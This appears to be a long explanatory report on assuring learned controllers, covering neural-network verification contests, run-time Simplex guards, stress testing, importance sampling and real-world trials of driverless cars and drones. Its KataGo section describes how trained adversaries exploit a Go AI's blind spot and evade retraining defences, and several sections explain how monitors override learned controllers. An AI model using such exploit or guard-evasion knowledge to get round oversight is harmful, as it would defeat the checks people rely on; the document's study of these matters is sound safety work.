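VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with time limits from 20 seconds to an hour per case. The table gives the best tool's result on six of the 2026 benchmarks.

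| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per case | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with stability certificate | 275 | 6 | 27 seconds | 68 proved, 12 refuted |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Aircraft taxiing from camera images | 203,000 | 4 | 15 minutes | 59 proved, 1 refuted |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 minutes | 0 proved, 36 refuted, 9 undecided |
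| Image classifier with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 proved, 33 refuted, 40 undecided |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 proved |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network has a perfect score partly because some of its 18 cases let only a single pixel change. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller, and two of them read more than 95% of German signs correctly. Their cases let every pixel change by between 1 and 15 units. No tool proved any of these cases, and the best tool found 36 misread images, each close to a correctly labelled sign. Faster verifiers could not prove the property in those 36 cases, because it is false.

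Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers trained this way on small photographs of ten kinds of object. A classifier trained to tolerate changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255 got 83.5% of test images right, and for 66.0% a verifier could also prove that no change of that size would alter the answer. The same design trained for 8 levels got only 57.2% right, and the verifier could also prove the answer stable for 35.5%. Even on networks trained to be verified, the leading tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 cases, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case.

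The tools also make mistakes. In the regular benchmarks, eight of the thirteen returned at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. An unfinished prototype accounted for 955 of these errors, but the tool in fourth place had 94, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. Rounding can also produce conflicting results. In a benchmark of 50 cases on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and two other tools found 17 counterexamples, so at least one case has both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers accept this when the violation is smaller than 0.0001, because a tool and the reference software can compute slightly different outputs for the same input.

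Some wrong answers would be hard to catch. ACT, a tool with ten errors elsewhere, claimed to prove all 200 cases about small vision transformers, while the next best tool managed 123. The benchmark's proposers had already removed cases with easily found counterexamples, so nobody could readily expose a false proof. ACT may be right, but before accepting a proof, a procurer should ask which tool produced it and whether a second tool agrees. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Such checks matter more as verifiers become easier to write. Two people at Stony Brook University built the runner-up in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the judges recorded no errors against it.

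### Proofs about the controller and the machine together

A proof about one output does not establish how the machine will behave over the next minute, because each command changes the next input. Suppose a car is $e$ metres from the lane centre and the network moves it back by $u$ metres in each time step, so its next offset is $e - u$. If a verifier proves that the correction is between 20% and 60% of the offset for every offset up to 1 metre, the next offset is between 40% and 80% of the present one. A car that starts 1 metre out is therefore within 11 centimetres of the centre after ten steps, and showing this requires no simulation.

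Interval arithmetic would fail here for the same reason as before. It would combine an offset anywhere between −1 and 1 with a correction anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6, giving a possible offset of up to 1.6 metres after one step. The range would grow with every further step. The proof works because it accounts for how the correction depends on the offset.

Engineers call a quantity that shrinks at every step a Lyapunov function. Here it is the size of the offset. For a drone with several positions, angles and speeds, such a quantity is hard to guess, so engineers often train a second network to supply one and then verify that it shrinks. The drone benchmark in the table does this for a four-rotor aircraft moving in two dimensions, and the two leading tools settled all 80 of its cases. A similar benchmark covers nine standard control tasks with two to six state variables and tests whether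 a learned certificate marks out a set of safe states that the machine never leaves. The best tools proved six of its twelve cases and refuted the other six.

These proofs also depend on a model of the machine and its surroundings. If a crosswind pushes the car by up to 10 centimetres per step, a car at the edge of the region ends up at most 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 metres out, and the proof still holds. If the wind pushes it by up to 25 centimetres, the car can end up 1.05 metres out, which is outside the region, and the proof no longer covers the next step. In the drone benchmark, the model of flight is a small network trained to imitate the aircraft's motion, so the proofs are about that network, and someone still has to measure how closely a real drone matches it.

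*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes full verification as intractable when the control loop includes a camera, other road users and weather. Learned components are hard to reason about, real surroundings are hard to describe, and a small amount of retraining can invalidate all the earlier analysis. The paper proposes dividing the system into parts and collecting the best available evidence for each.

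Their example is emergency braking with three distance sensors. The manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The learned camera system has no guarantee. The car uses the median of the three readings, which always lies between the radar and laser readings or equals one of them. If the radar and laser are both within half a metre of the true distance, the median must be as well, whatever the camera outputs. Engineers can prove this and focus their simulated tests on narrow vehicles and bad weather.

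This approach can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the sensor guarantees cover 80% of driving. By the $3/r$ rule, 3,000 failure-free simulated runs in the other 20% show with 95% confidence that the failure rate there is below 0.1%, or 0.02% of all driving. The same 3,000 runs spread across all conditions would show only that the overall rate is below 0.1%. In case studies of a simplified braking system and a drone, Vin and colleagues obtained stronger results than whole-system testing did with the same computing budget. But the result depends on the accuracy of the manufacturers' guarantees, the estimate of how often they apply, and the braking rate the engineers assumed.

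### Why "recognise a pedestrian" resists specification

Engineers can check a distance estimate against a tape measure. To verify that a network recognises pedestrians, they would have to define which images contain one in terms of pixel values, and nobody can do that. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write that safety requirements concern objects, positions and how things change over time, not pixels. They argue that a verified property of a network gives practical assurance only when someone has connected it to what the whole system must do.

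The usual substitute is to prove robustness, meaning that the network's answer on a photograph labelled by a person stays the same when the pixels change slightly. The 2026 competition included a reduced version of the YOLO object detector that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A case counted as proved if at least one predicted box still named the right object after any small change to the image, and the best tool proved 66 of 72. That is a good result for perception, but it covers only small changes to the test images, so it does not show that the detector will recognise the next pedestrian the camera sees.

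The neighbourhoods can also be extremely small. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the verifier had to show that a classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves slightly. The leading tools proved 93 of 100 cases, with movements of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. Vibration alone moves a camera on a vehicle much further.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, object that the property people want is accurate perception, not robustness, since a robust network can give the same wrong answer for every image in a neighbourhood. They also say that the methods for guaranteed robustness had not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car. The 2026 results are stronger than those available to them, but the result for the reduced detector does not overturn that judgement.

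The aircraft-taxiing benchmark puts an image generator in front of the controller so that engineers can describe the input region in metres and degrees instead of pixels. The generator produces a camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that stand for variation in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 cases. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include a flooded taxiway or a worn centre line. Engineers still need ordinary testing to check the generator against real taxiways.

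### Guards that override the network

Engineers can also leave the network unproved and prove something simpler about the system around it. This is the idea of the Simplex architecture, the standard design for a run-time guard. It has four parts:

- the learned controller, which drives as long as nothing is wrong;
- a monitor, which checks whether the next command would bring the machine too close to a safety limit;
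- a switch, which takes control away from the network if it would;
- a backup controller, which is usually simple and cautious.

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with an obstacle ahead and a backup that brakes in a straight line. If the guard takes $t$ seconds to act and the brakes slow the car by $a$ metres per second every second, the distance needed to stop from speed $v$ is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

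With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and 33 metres while braking, or 43 metres in all. The engineers set the monitor to intervene when the obstacle is 43 metres away. They can then prove that the car always stops in time, however badly the network drives.

On a wet road the same brakes might manage only 3 m/s², which makes the stopping distance 77 metres. The monitor still does not brake until 43 metres, so the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s², which is false on this road. A procurer who receives a proof about a guard should therefore read its assumptions first and ask what evidence supports each one in the intended ODD.

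The cautious alternative is to assume braking of 3 m/s² everywhere. On a dry road the guard would then brake for an obstacle 77 metres away, 1.7 seconds earlier than necessary, when the network could still have dealt with it smoothly. The guard would also have to limit the car's speed to suit the range of its sensors. With a range of 50 metres, it could allow 78 km/h if it assumed braking of 6 m/s², but only 57 km/h if it assumed 3 m/s². Much of the network's capability, which the buyer paid for, would go unused. Frequent interventions can also cause harm, because hard braking raises the risk of a collision from behind.

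In the traditional design, the backup stays in control once it takes over, so one false alarm ends the mission. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the switch hand control back, and retrains the network while the machine operates so that it needs fewer interventions. Its case studies were a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and a controller for an artificial pancreas. Retraining a network normally means that its past operating record no longer counts as evidence. With a guard, the main safety argument still holds because the guard has not changed, but engineers must measure again how often the new network triggers it.

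The traditional design also requires a proof that the backup is safe, which is difficult when the best available backup is another complicated controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks during operation. One way to do this is to compute a complete escape plan at every step and let the learned controller act only if a safe plan would still exist afterwards. Otherwise, the machine carries out the last plan that passed. They prove that their design is safe and apply it to modelled groups of F-16s, which never collide even though the neural networks flying them occasionally issue unsafe commands.

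### Guards on real machines

Moving from models to hardware brings in people and other safeguards, as two detailed designs show. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes an illustrative scenario in which a small ground robot measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A safety wrapper compares each reading with two thresholds. Above the lower one, the robot slows down but continues its route, and above the higher one, it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. In both modes it ignores its operators so that they cannot override the protection. A low battery ends the mission.

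The wrapper has so few states that a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a model, can examine all of them. No one could do that with a learned controller. But the design also shows how hard it is to choose a good backup, since proving that the backup always halts the machine is much easier than showing that halting is safe. A robot that halts above the higher threshold is in a highly radioactive place, and somebody may have to go there to fetch it. Stopping can be dangerous for a car in a motorway lane, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight.

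*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a hypothetical flight test. A piloted aircraft flies planned manoeuvres inside a geofence, a boundary it must not cross, while a network steers a second aircraft into formation with it. A run-time guard monitors the network, and a safety pilot on board watches for violations of the safety limits and must be ready to take over at any moment. One aim is to see how well a network trained without the guard can join the formation. This is worth testing because a network trained with a guard may come to depend on it. However, with so many layers of protection, a clean flight would not show which of them had kept the aircraft safe. The same problem applies to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that learned controllers have flown with safety pilots aboard, which is covered with the trials in the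 next section.

### When the guard depends on learned perception

The braking guard depends on a measurement of the distance to the obstacle. If a learned perception system supplies that distance, its errors also affect the guard. For example, a pedestrian the system fails to detect will be missing from the guard's calculation too. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that engineers can assure by conventional means from guards that rely on AI to perceive their surroundings, and they do not consider the second kind assured.

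Their first reply is that some machines do not need learned perception for safety. An unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a geofence, and a conventional navigation system can check its position and steer it back. Designers can sometimes change the job to make this possible, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track so that it doesn't have to recognise cyclists. This is the most convincing of their answers, and it often works in a port or a warehouse but usually not on a city street.

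For ordinary roads, Bloomfield and Rushby consider a simple backup like the automatic emergency braking in many cars, which conventional software can run. They acknowledge that forward collisions are only one kind of accident, citing a study that sorts 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. They also note that tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing emergency braking did nothing about sideways collisions at intersections. But they report the view that the cause of an emergency matters little in the last second, because the car can only brake or swerve. That holds only if the simple sensors detect the danger and the software can tell whether to brake or swerve.

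A guard could instead have its own learned perception, with different sensors or training data. The two perception systems could still fail together, as BMW's three channels could, and Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the two failure rates. When the systems disagree, the car must either brake for objects that may not exist or decide which system to ignore.

Their preferred answer is to use several layers, as nuclear power stations do. The learned controller drives, a second learned system checks its actions, and a conventional backup can override both. The main safety claim rests only on the backup. The learned guard just has to reduce how often the backup brakes hard. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command every 1,000 km and the learned guard catches 95% of them. The backup then intervenes once in 20,000 km, and testers can check that rate with about 60,000 km of driving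 without an intervention. Showing that the learned guard prevents deaths would require the far greater mileages in the previous section.

There is also a statistical reason to want an assured backup. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only an even chance of $n$ more failure-free hours when the only evidence is $n$ failure-free hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the same record can support an expectation of about $10n$ further failure-free hours if assessors already have strong grounds to believe that the component contains no faults. They suggest that systems with learned components may not qualify, because nobody understands those components well enough to have such grounds.

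The scheme still depends on a backup that covers the main hazards without constant false alarms. To help, Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the ODD into much smaller pieces, or micro-ODDs, with a separate backup for each. Radar and emergency braking might serve in dense traffic, while on a motorway a camera with conventional image processing could look further ahead and adjust the speed. The detector that chooses the right backup must also be assured, though they think its task is rather simple.

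That may be true for telling a motorway from a traffic jam. It is less obvious for telling a wet road from a dry one, where choosing the wrong backup would cause the 14 m/s collision again, and a thin film of ice is difficult even for a person to see. When the detector cannot distinguish the conditions, the safe choice is the backup that assumes the weakest braking, so the car would have to drive at the slower speed.

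## Tests in simulation and trials on real machines

A proof about a braking guard assumes a certain grip on the road, which engineers have to measure on real roads. They also have to test anything they cannot specify precisely enough to prove, such as pedestrian recognition. Ordinary driving produces this evidence slowly, because it takes about $3/r$ kilometres without a failure to show that the failure rate is below $r$ per kilometre. Testers therefore choose or generate difficult situations, mostly in simulation, and repeat a few of them on real machines.

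### Choosing the situations

Scenario-based testing puts the system into particular situations instead of counting kilometres. A scenario is a type of situation, such as a car cutting in, and a test case fixes its details, such as the gap and the speeds. *Development of Test Cases for Automated Vehicle Driving Safety Assessment* used drone video to model how drivers change lanes at expressway exits. It simulated 648 combinations of conditions and kept the 68 in which a time-based safety measure fell between 0.4 and 1.0 seconds.

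*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test that an independent body could run without access to a car's software. Part of it resembles a human driving test. One skill tested is responding to a cut-in, where each case is defined by two numbers, the gap to the other car and the difference in speed. If the test car is faster by $\Delta v$ and the gap is $g$, it must brake at about $\Delta v^2/2g$ to avoid a collision, ignoring its reaction time. A car going 10 m/s faster with a 20-metre gap must brake at 2.5 m/s². With an 8-metre gap it must brake hard, at 6.25 m/s².

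The team compared the braking each case required with the braking of human drivers in recorded cut-ins. They rated a case medium risk if between 1% and 10% of drivers had braked that hard, and high risk if fewer than 1% had. They left out trivial cases and those no human driver could have handled.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 14 skills in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They ran every case three times, because the same software can behave differently in the same situation, and Autoware failed a skill if it collided even once. It passed six. It never hit a pedestrian on a marked crossing, but it collided in 79% of runs when the pedestrian crossed somewhere else.

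Autoware collided in 2.6% of 273 runs with unprotected left turns, and a test with 20 runs would have missed this failure about 60% of the time. Even a larger test can miss rare failures. Autoware had no collisions in 108 cut-in runs, but a car that crashed in 1% of such runs would have about a one-in-three chance of the same result. The cases are deliberately difficult, so this does not mean crashing in 1% of cut-ins on the road. A car can also avoid collisions and still drive badly. Autoware overreacted to the other car in 81% of the cut-in runs, which risks a collision from behind.

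Test designers can also take scenarios from documents, and Zheng and colleagues describe two tools that use AI models to do this. TARGET turns traffic rules into tests of whether a car obeys them, and SAFE reconstructs crashes from accident reports and road sketches. Both tools first write a structured description of the scene. TARGET checks this description before running the test, because a language model can easily write a plausible but wrong test.

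Testers also need a way to decide when they have tested enough. One proposal was to count how many of a network's neurons the tests activate, but Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that activating more neurons does not necessarily reveal more faults. They prefer to measure how many kinds of interaction, hazard and boundary condition the tests have covered. This is a better measure, but it counts only the situations somebody has thought to describe.

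### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing hands part of the job of thinking up situations to an algorithm. The tester supplies a simulator and a definition of failure, such as a collision. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes it as a search for the most likely path to a failure, which needs no knowledge of the system's internals. The search controls the surroundings, for example how a pedestrian moves or how noisy a sensor is, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm gradually learns which choices lead to a crash. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) gives the formal problem:

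$$\max_{a_0, \dots, a_t} P(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E$$

Here $s$ is the state of the simulation at each step, $a$ is what the surroundings do, and $E$ is the set of states that count as failures.

The probability matters because almost any car will crash if its surroundings behave strangely enough. Suppose a simulated pedestrian takes a typical step with probability 0.9 and lunges sideways with probability 0.01. Over 20 steps, a particular crash that needs one lunge has a probability of about 0.0014, and one that needs two lunges has a probability of about 0.000015. The search will rank the first crash higher because it is 90 times more likely, and it is also far more useful to an engineer.

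Researchers first used adaptive stress testing on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars, using a neural network that found likelier failures than an older tree-search method, and found them more efficiently. Realistic simulators are slow, so *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) finds failures in a crude simulator and then adapts them to a detailed one. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures in one system that do not occur in another, which can reveal faults introduced by a software update.

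The search can still waste effort. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that it tended to produce crashes that no driver could have avoided and to rediscover the same kinds of failure. Adding knowledge about driving produced a wider range of failures. What counts as a failure is also not always obvious. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. It proposes measuring something continuous, such as the shortest time to a collision, and estimating how often that measure falls below a safe level.

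A crash found by the search shows that a weakness exists, at least in the simulator, but finding none shows only that this search, with this budget, did not find one. The search also finds individual crashes without estimating the overall crash rate, and a thousand unlikely crashes may together be more common than the most likely one.

### What happened to KataGo

The best-known example of a system whose good average performance hid a weakness is the Go program KataGo, which plays far better than any human. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games. This adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards positions in which KataGo's stones form a ring. KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger until too late. Human experts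 learned the method and consistently beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

KataGo's excellent record against ordinary opponents was poor evidence of how it would play in these positions, because those opponents had no reason to aim for them. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so its training opponent had the same weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest, starting a small share of training games from ring positions. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary, but a newly trained one won 56% of its games against the strongest version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 continuations before each move. Another adversary won 91% of its games against a slightly older version with a different tactic, in which KataGo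 gives away two stones for no good reason. KataGo examined only 512 continuations per move in those games, which is still enough for superhuman play.

The second defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier attacks. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, then beat it in 81% of games when the program examined 512 continuations per move. This adversary won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096, but the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536.

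The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to an adapted version of the ring attack.

Tseng and colleagues do not conclude from these 2024 results that the problem is hopeless. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their experiments, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence.

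Traffic is less hostile than Go because other drivers do not usually study a car's software to make it crash, so a weakness that only a trained opponent can reach may never matter on the road. But KataGo's retraining resembles what a car company does when it finds a dangerous scenario, adds examples to the training data and checks that the new version passes. The retrained KataGo passed the old test but still lost in closely related positions. A procurer should therefore ask whether the supplier ran a fresh search for weaknesses on the final version, and how much computing the search used.

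### Making rare events common, then correcting for it

An insurer also needs to know how often failures will happen. Importance sampling answers this by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then giving each resulting crash less weight. If $x_i$ is everything the surrounding traffic did in run $i$, the estimated crash rate over $n$ runs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{crash}(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

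where $\text{crash}(x_i)$ is 1 if the run ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, $p$ is how likely that traffic is in real life, and $q$ is how likely it is in the test.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once per million miles on real roads, and a tester makes it happen once per 100 simulated runs of one mile each. Each simulated cut-in then has a weight of one millionth divided by one hundredth, or 1/10,000. In 10,000 runs there are about 100 cut-ins, and 5 of them end in a crash. The estimated rate is 5 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000, which is 5 crashes per 100 million miles. At the real-world frequency, 10,000 runs would have had only a 1% chance of including even one cut-in. Because the estimate is based on only 5 crashes, its 95% range is still about 1.6 to 11.7 crashes per 100 million miles.

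The calculation relies on knowing how often the cut-in happens on real roads. If it happens ten times per million miles, the weight should be 1/1,000 and the true rate is 50 crashes per 100 million miles, ten times the estimate. The simulation results would be the same in either case, so only data from real roads can reveal the error.

A subtler problem is that this method can miss failures in ordinary driving. Suppose the car also has an unknown fault that makes it swerve off an empty road once in 100,000 miles. That adds 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, 200 times the number from cut-ins. The tester did nothing to make the fault more common, so the 9,900 runs without a cut-in have only about a 9% chance of showing it. The other 91% of the time, the estimate is about 5 crashes per 100 million miles, when the true rate is about 1,005. If the fault does appear, a single crash raises the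 estimate to about 10,000. Statisticians call the method unbiased because the average over many repetitions of the whole test would be correct, but a buyer sees only one repetition.

Nobody can list every ordinary condition that might confuse a learned controller. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

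### The thousand-fold and hundred-thousand-fold claims

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known use of importance sampling on driverless cars. The background cars normally behave like recorded human drivers, but at selected moments a neural network raises the chance that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in. Feng and colleagues trained this network by discarding the uneventful moments, as the "curse of rarity" argument suggests, and joining the critical ones together. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the time steps learned nothing useful.

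They compared the methods by the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. Ordinary simulation needs about 30 crashes for that, since $(1.645/0.3)^2 \approx 30$. Their simulated car crashed about 1.6 times in every 10 million runs of 400 metres, so ordinary simulation would take about 190 million runs. Their method took an average of 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. For simulated trips of 25 km, it took about 940 times fewer runs.

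They also ran 234 million ordinary simulations and compared the results. The overall crash rates, crash types and severities agreed within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that the weighting works when the simulated traffic is correct by definition.

The 100,000-fold figure comes from tests in which a real Lincoln running Autoware drove around a highway track and the Mcity track among virtual cars. Feng and colleagues reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with 25 million and 21 million ordinary runs. The figures for ordinary runs are calculated, because nobody could drive a car around a track that many times, so this result has not been checked by brute force as the simulation result was. All these ratios count only test runs, not the computing needed to train the background cars.

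The later work has come largely from the same people. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the group's simulator, repeats the claim of a 1,000- to 100,000-fold saving. In 2026, Liu and colleagues used the method for the second part of their proposed test. From about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, they estimated that Autoware would crash about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Four of the nine researchers had also worked on the 2023 study, so this is not an independent check.

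The new figure is hard to reconcile with the old one. If Feng and colleagues calculated their 21 million runs with the same formula, Autoware crashed about 1.4 times per million runs at Mcity. The version of Autoware and the simulated traffic had both changed by 2026, and one rate is per run while the other is per mile. But a gap of about a thousandfold on the same track needs an explanation before a regulator relies on such numbers.

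The method was more clearly successful at finding faults. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck whenever another car entered at a particular position relative to it, and the developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also did not give way to aggressive drivers when it had priority, which led to several crashes. At traffic lights, it stopped for cars that were facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for the lights.

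Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the car the exact position of every object, so these tests don't show how well Autoware perceives its surroundings. This method doesn't work for a system that steers directly from camera images, so the tester has to simulate the images as well.

### How closely simulation matches reality

Liu and colleagues compared their simulated human drivers with five years of crash data from Michigan. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and the real ones 3.00 times. The mix of crash types and locations also resembled Ann Arbor's crash record. Liu and colleagues had no real data to check the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

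The simulated accident rate matches the real one partly because TeraSim's developers adjust how often dangerous manoeuvres occur to make it match. A simulator can have the right total and still contain too few cut-ins and too many drivers running red lights. These errors would cancel out for the human drivers it was adjusted to, but a car that handles one hazard well and the other badly would get the wrong score. The simulated crash types also match real ones, which makes a large error of this kind less likely but provides little evidence about how people behave around a driverless car.

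A simulator can reproduce a vehicle's average behaviour but understate how much that behaviour varies. *Analysis of a Driving Simulator's Steering System* compared autonomous driving in a simulator and on equivalent stretches of road. Average speeds were at most about 1 km/h higher in the simulator, but the standard deviation of speed was up to 3.2% on the road and only up to 0.7% in the simulator, or 1.6 and 0.35 km/h at 50 km/h. If a crash were possible only when the car was at least 5 km/h above its average speed, and speeds were normally distributed, the car would reach that speed about once in 1,100 occasions on the road and practically never in the simulator.

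Liu and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln with Autoware around Mcity among virtual cars, and saw crashes consistent with those in the simulation. The test again ran without the perception software and with simulated traffic. It was therefore a useful check on whether real steering, brakes and tyres changed the outcome, but it could not show whether the traffic was realistic. Liu and colleagues name sensor data and human behaviour as the two main sources of the remaining gap between simulation and reality, and say that reproducing human driving over long periods is still a significant challenge.

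### Small numbers of real trials

A physical trial removes doubts about the simulator, but each attempt takes much longer. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software at Mcity. The car drove at about 20 mph towards a dummy vehicle turning left across its path, and then a dummy child crossing the road. Both dummies rode on flat robotic platforms that a car can drive over. The Tesla passed all five cases in each scenario. The team intended to show that outsiders can test a commercial car, not to judge Tesla.

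Ten successes out of ten sounds impressive, but it is weak evidence of reliability. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest success rate that the result supports with 95% confidence:

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a machine succeeds in all 20 trials, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate, $p$, is 0.861. A machine that fails one time in seven would still complete all 20 trials about 5% of the time.

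| Trials, all successful | Success rate supported at 95% confidence | Chance of this result if 1 attempt in 100 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 74% | 90% |
| 20 | above 86% | 82% |
| 50 | above 94% | 61% |
| 100 | above 97% | 37% |
| 300 | above 99% | 5% |

As with test mileage, these figures hold only for trials that resemble the intended use. The Tesla cases were more demanding than ordinary driving because the team chose some of them from the high-risk range, so passing them is stronger evidence than ten uneventful trips. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) notes that a crash rate estimated from about 100 or fewer randomly drawn scenarios is too unstable to use.

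Trials on real machines can provide evidence that simulation cannot. In 2023, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA said that the safety pilots aboard did not have to switch the controller off during the dogfights. This is strong evidence of capability, because a controller trained in simulation had coped with real aerodynamics, sensors and delays while flying close to another aircraft.

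The flights are much weaker evidence about rare errors. The teams kept changing the software between flights, so each version had little flying time. Even 30 flights of one version without a serious error would show only that such errors occur in fewer than about one flight in ten. The flights also followed a plan, in airspace set aside for testing, with people on board to prevent an accident.

In 2023, an autonomous drone called Swift, from the University of Zurich, beat three champion human pilots in races around an indoor course, although it lost some races too. Its developers trained the controller in simulation and used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator's errors. This was a better way to deal with the gap between simulation and reality than only making the simulator more detailed, because the real flights showed where it was wrong. But races reward speed, and a drone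 can win a championship while crashing in one race in ten, which would be unacceptable for a machine carrying passengers. Success on one course that the drone had trained for also gives little evidence of how it would fly outdoors in wind.

Robot arms are cheaper to test than aircraft, but someone usually has to put the objects back after each attempt. Evaluations of learned robot policies (controllers that typically turn camera images and an instruction into movements) often rely on a few dozen attempts per task or fewer. That is enough to show that a robot can fold a towel, but rarely enough to show which of two good policies is better. For example, if one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts and another in 15 of 20, a difference at least this large would occur about 40% of the time even if the two were equally good.

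*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines with learned controllers, points out that a task completion rate does not separate safe successes from those achieved through unsafe behaviour. A robot that puts every box on the shelf but swings its arm past a worker's head would score 100%. Evaluators also need to record near misses and excessive force.

For some uses, the number of trials needed is practical. A warehouse that wants to show with 95% confidence that a robot drops fewer than one item in a thousand needs about 3,000 attempts without a drop. At one minute each, these take one robot 50 hours. The result holds only if the items and lighting in the trials match those in the warehouse and nobody updates the software. Showing with the same confidence that the robot injures someone in fewer than one operation in a million would take about 50,000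 hours without an injury, or nearly six years of continuous running.

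## Crash rates of driverless vehicles in service

A taxi fleet in daily service provides millions of miles of evidence, compared with the dozens of results from track trials. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles (miles with no human driver) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. No other learned system has as large a record in public use. Outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate because the company publishes its mileage, which its competitors do not.

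### How the record grew

Waymo's researchers first compared its fleet with human drivers after 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. Their peer-reviewed 2025 study covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and that crashes with no other vehicle also caused significantly fewer injuries. Waymo has since extended the totals using the same method, but the journal's reviewers saw only the method and the earlier data.

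The table shows how many fewer crashes Waymo reported than it would expect from human drivers. The first row uses the rounded figures in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*.

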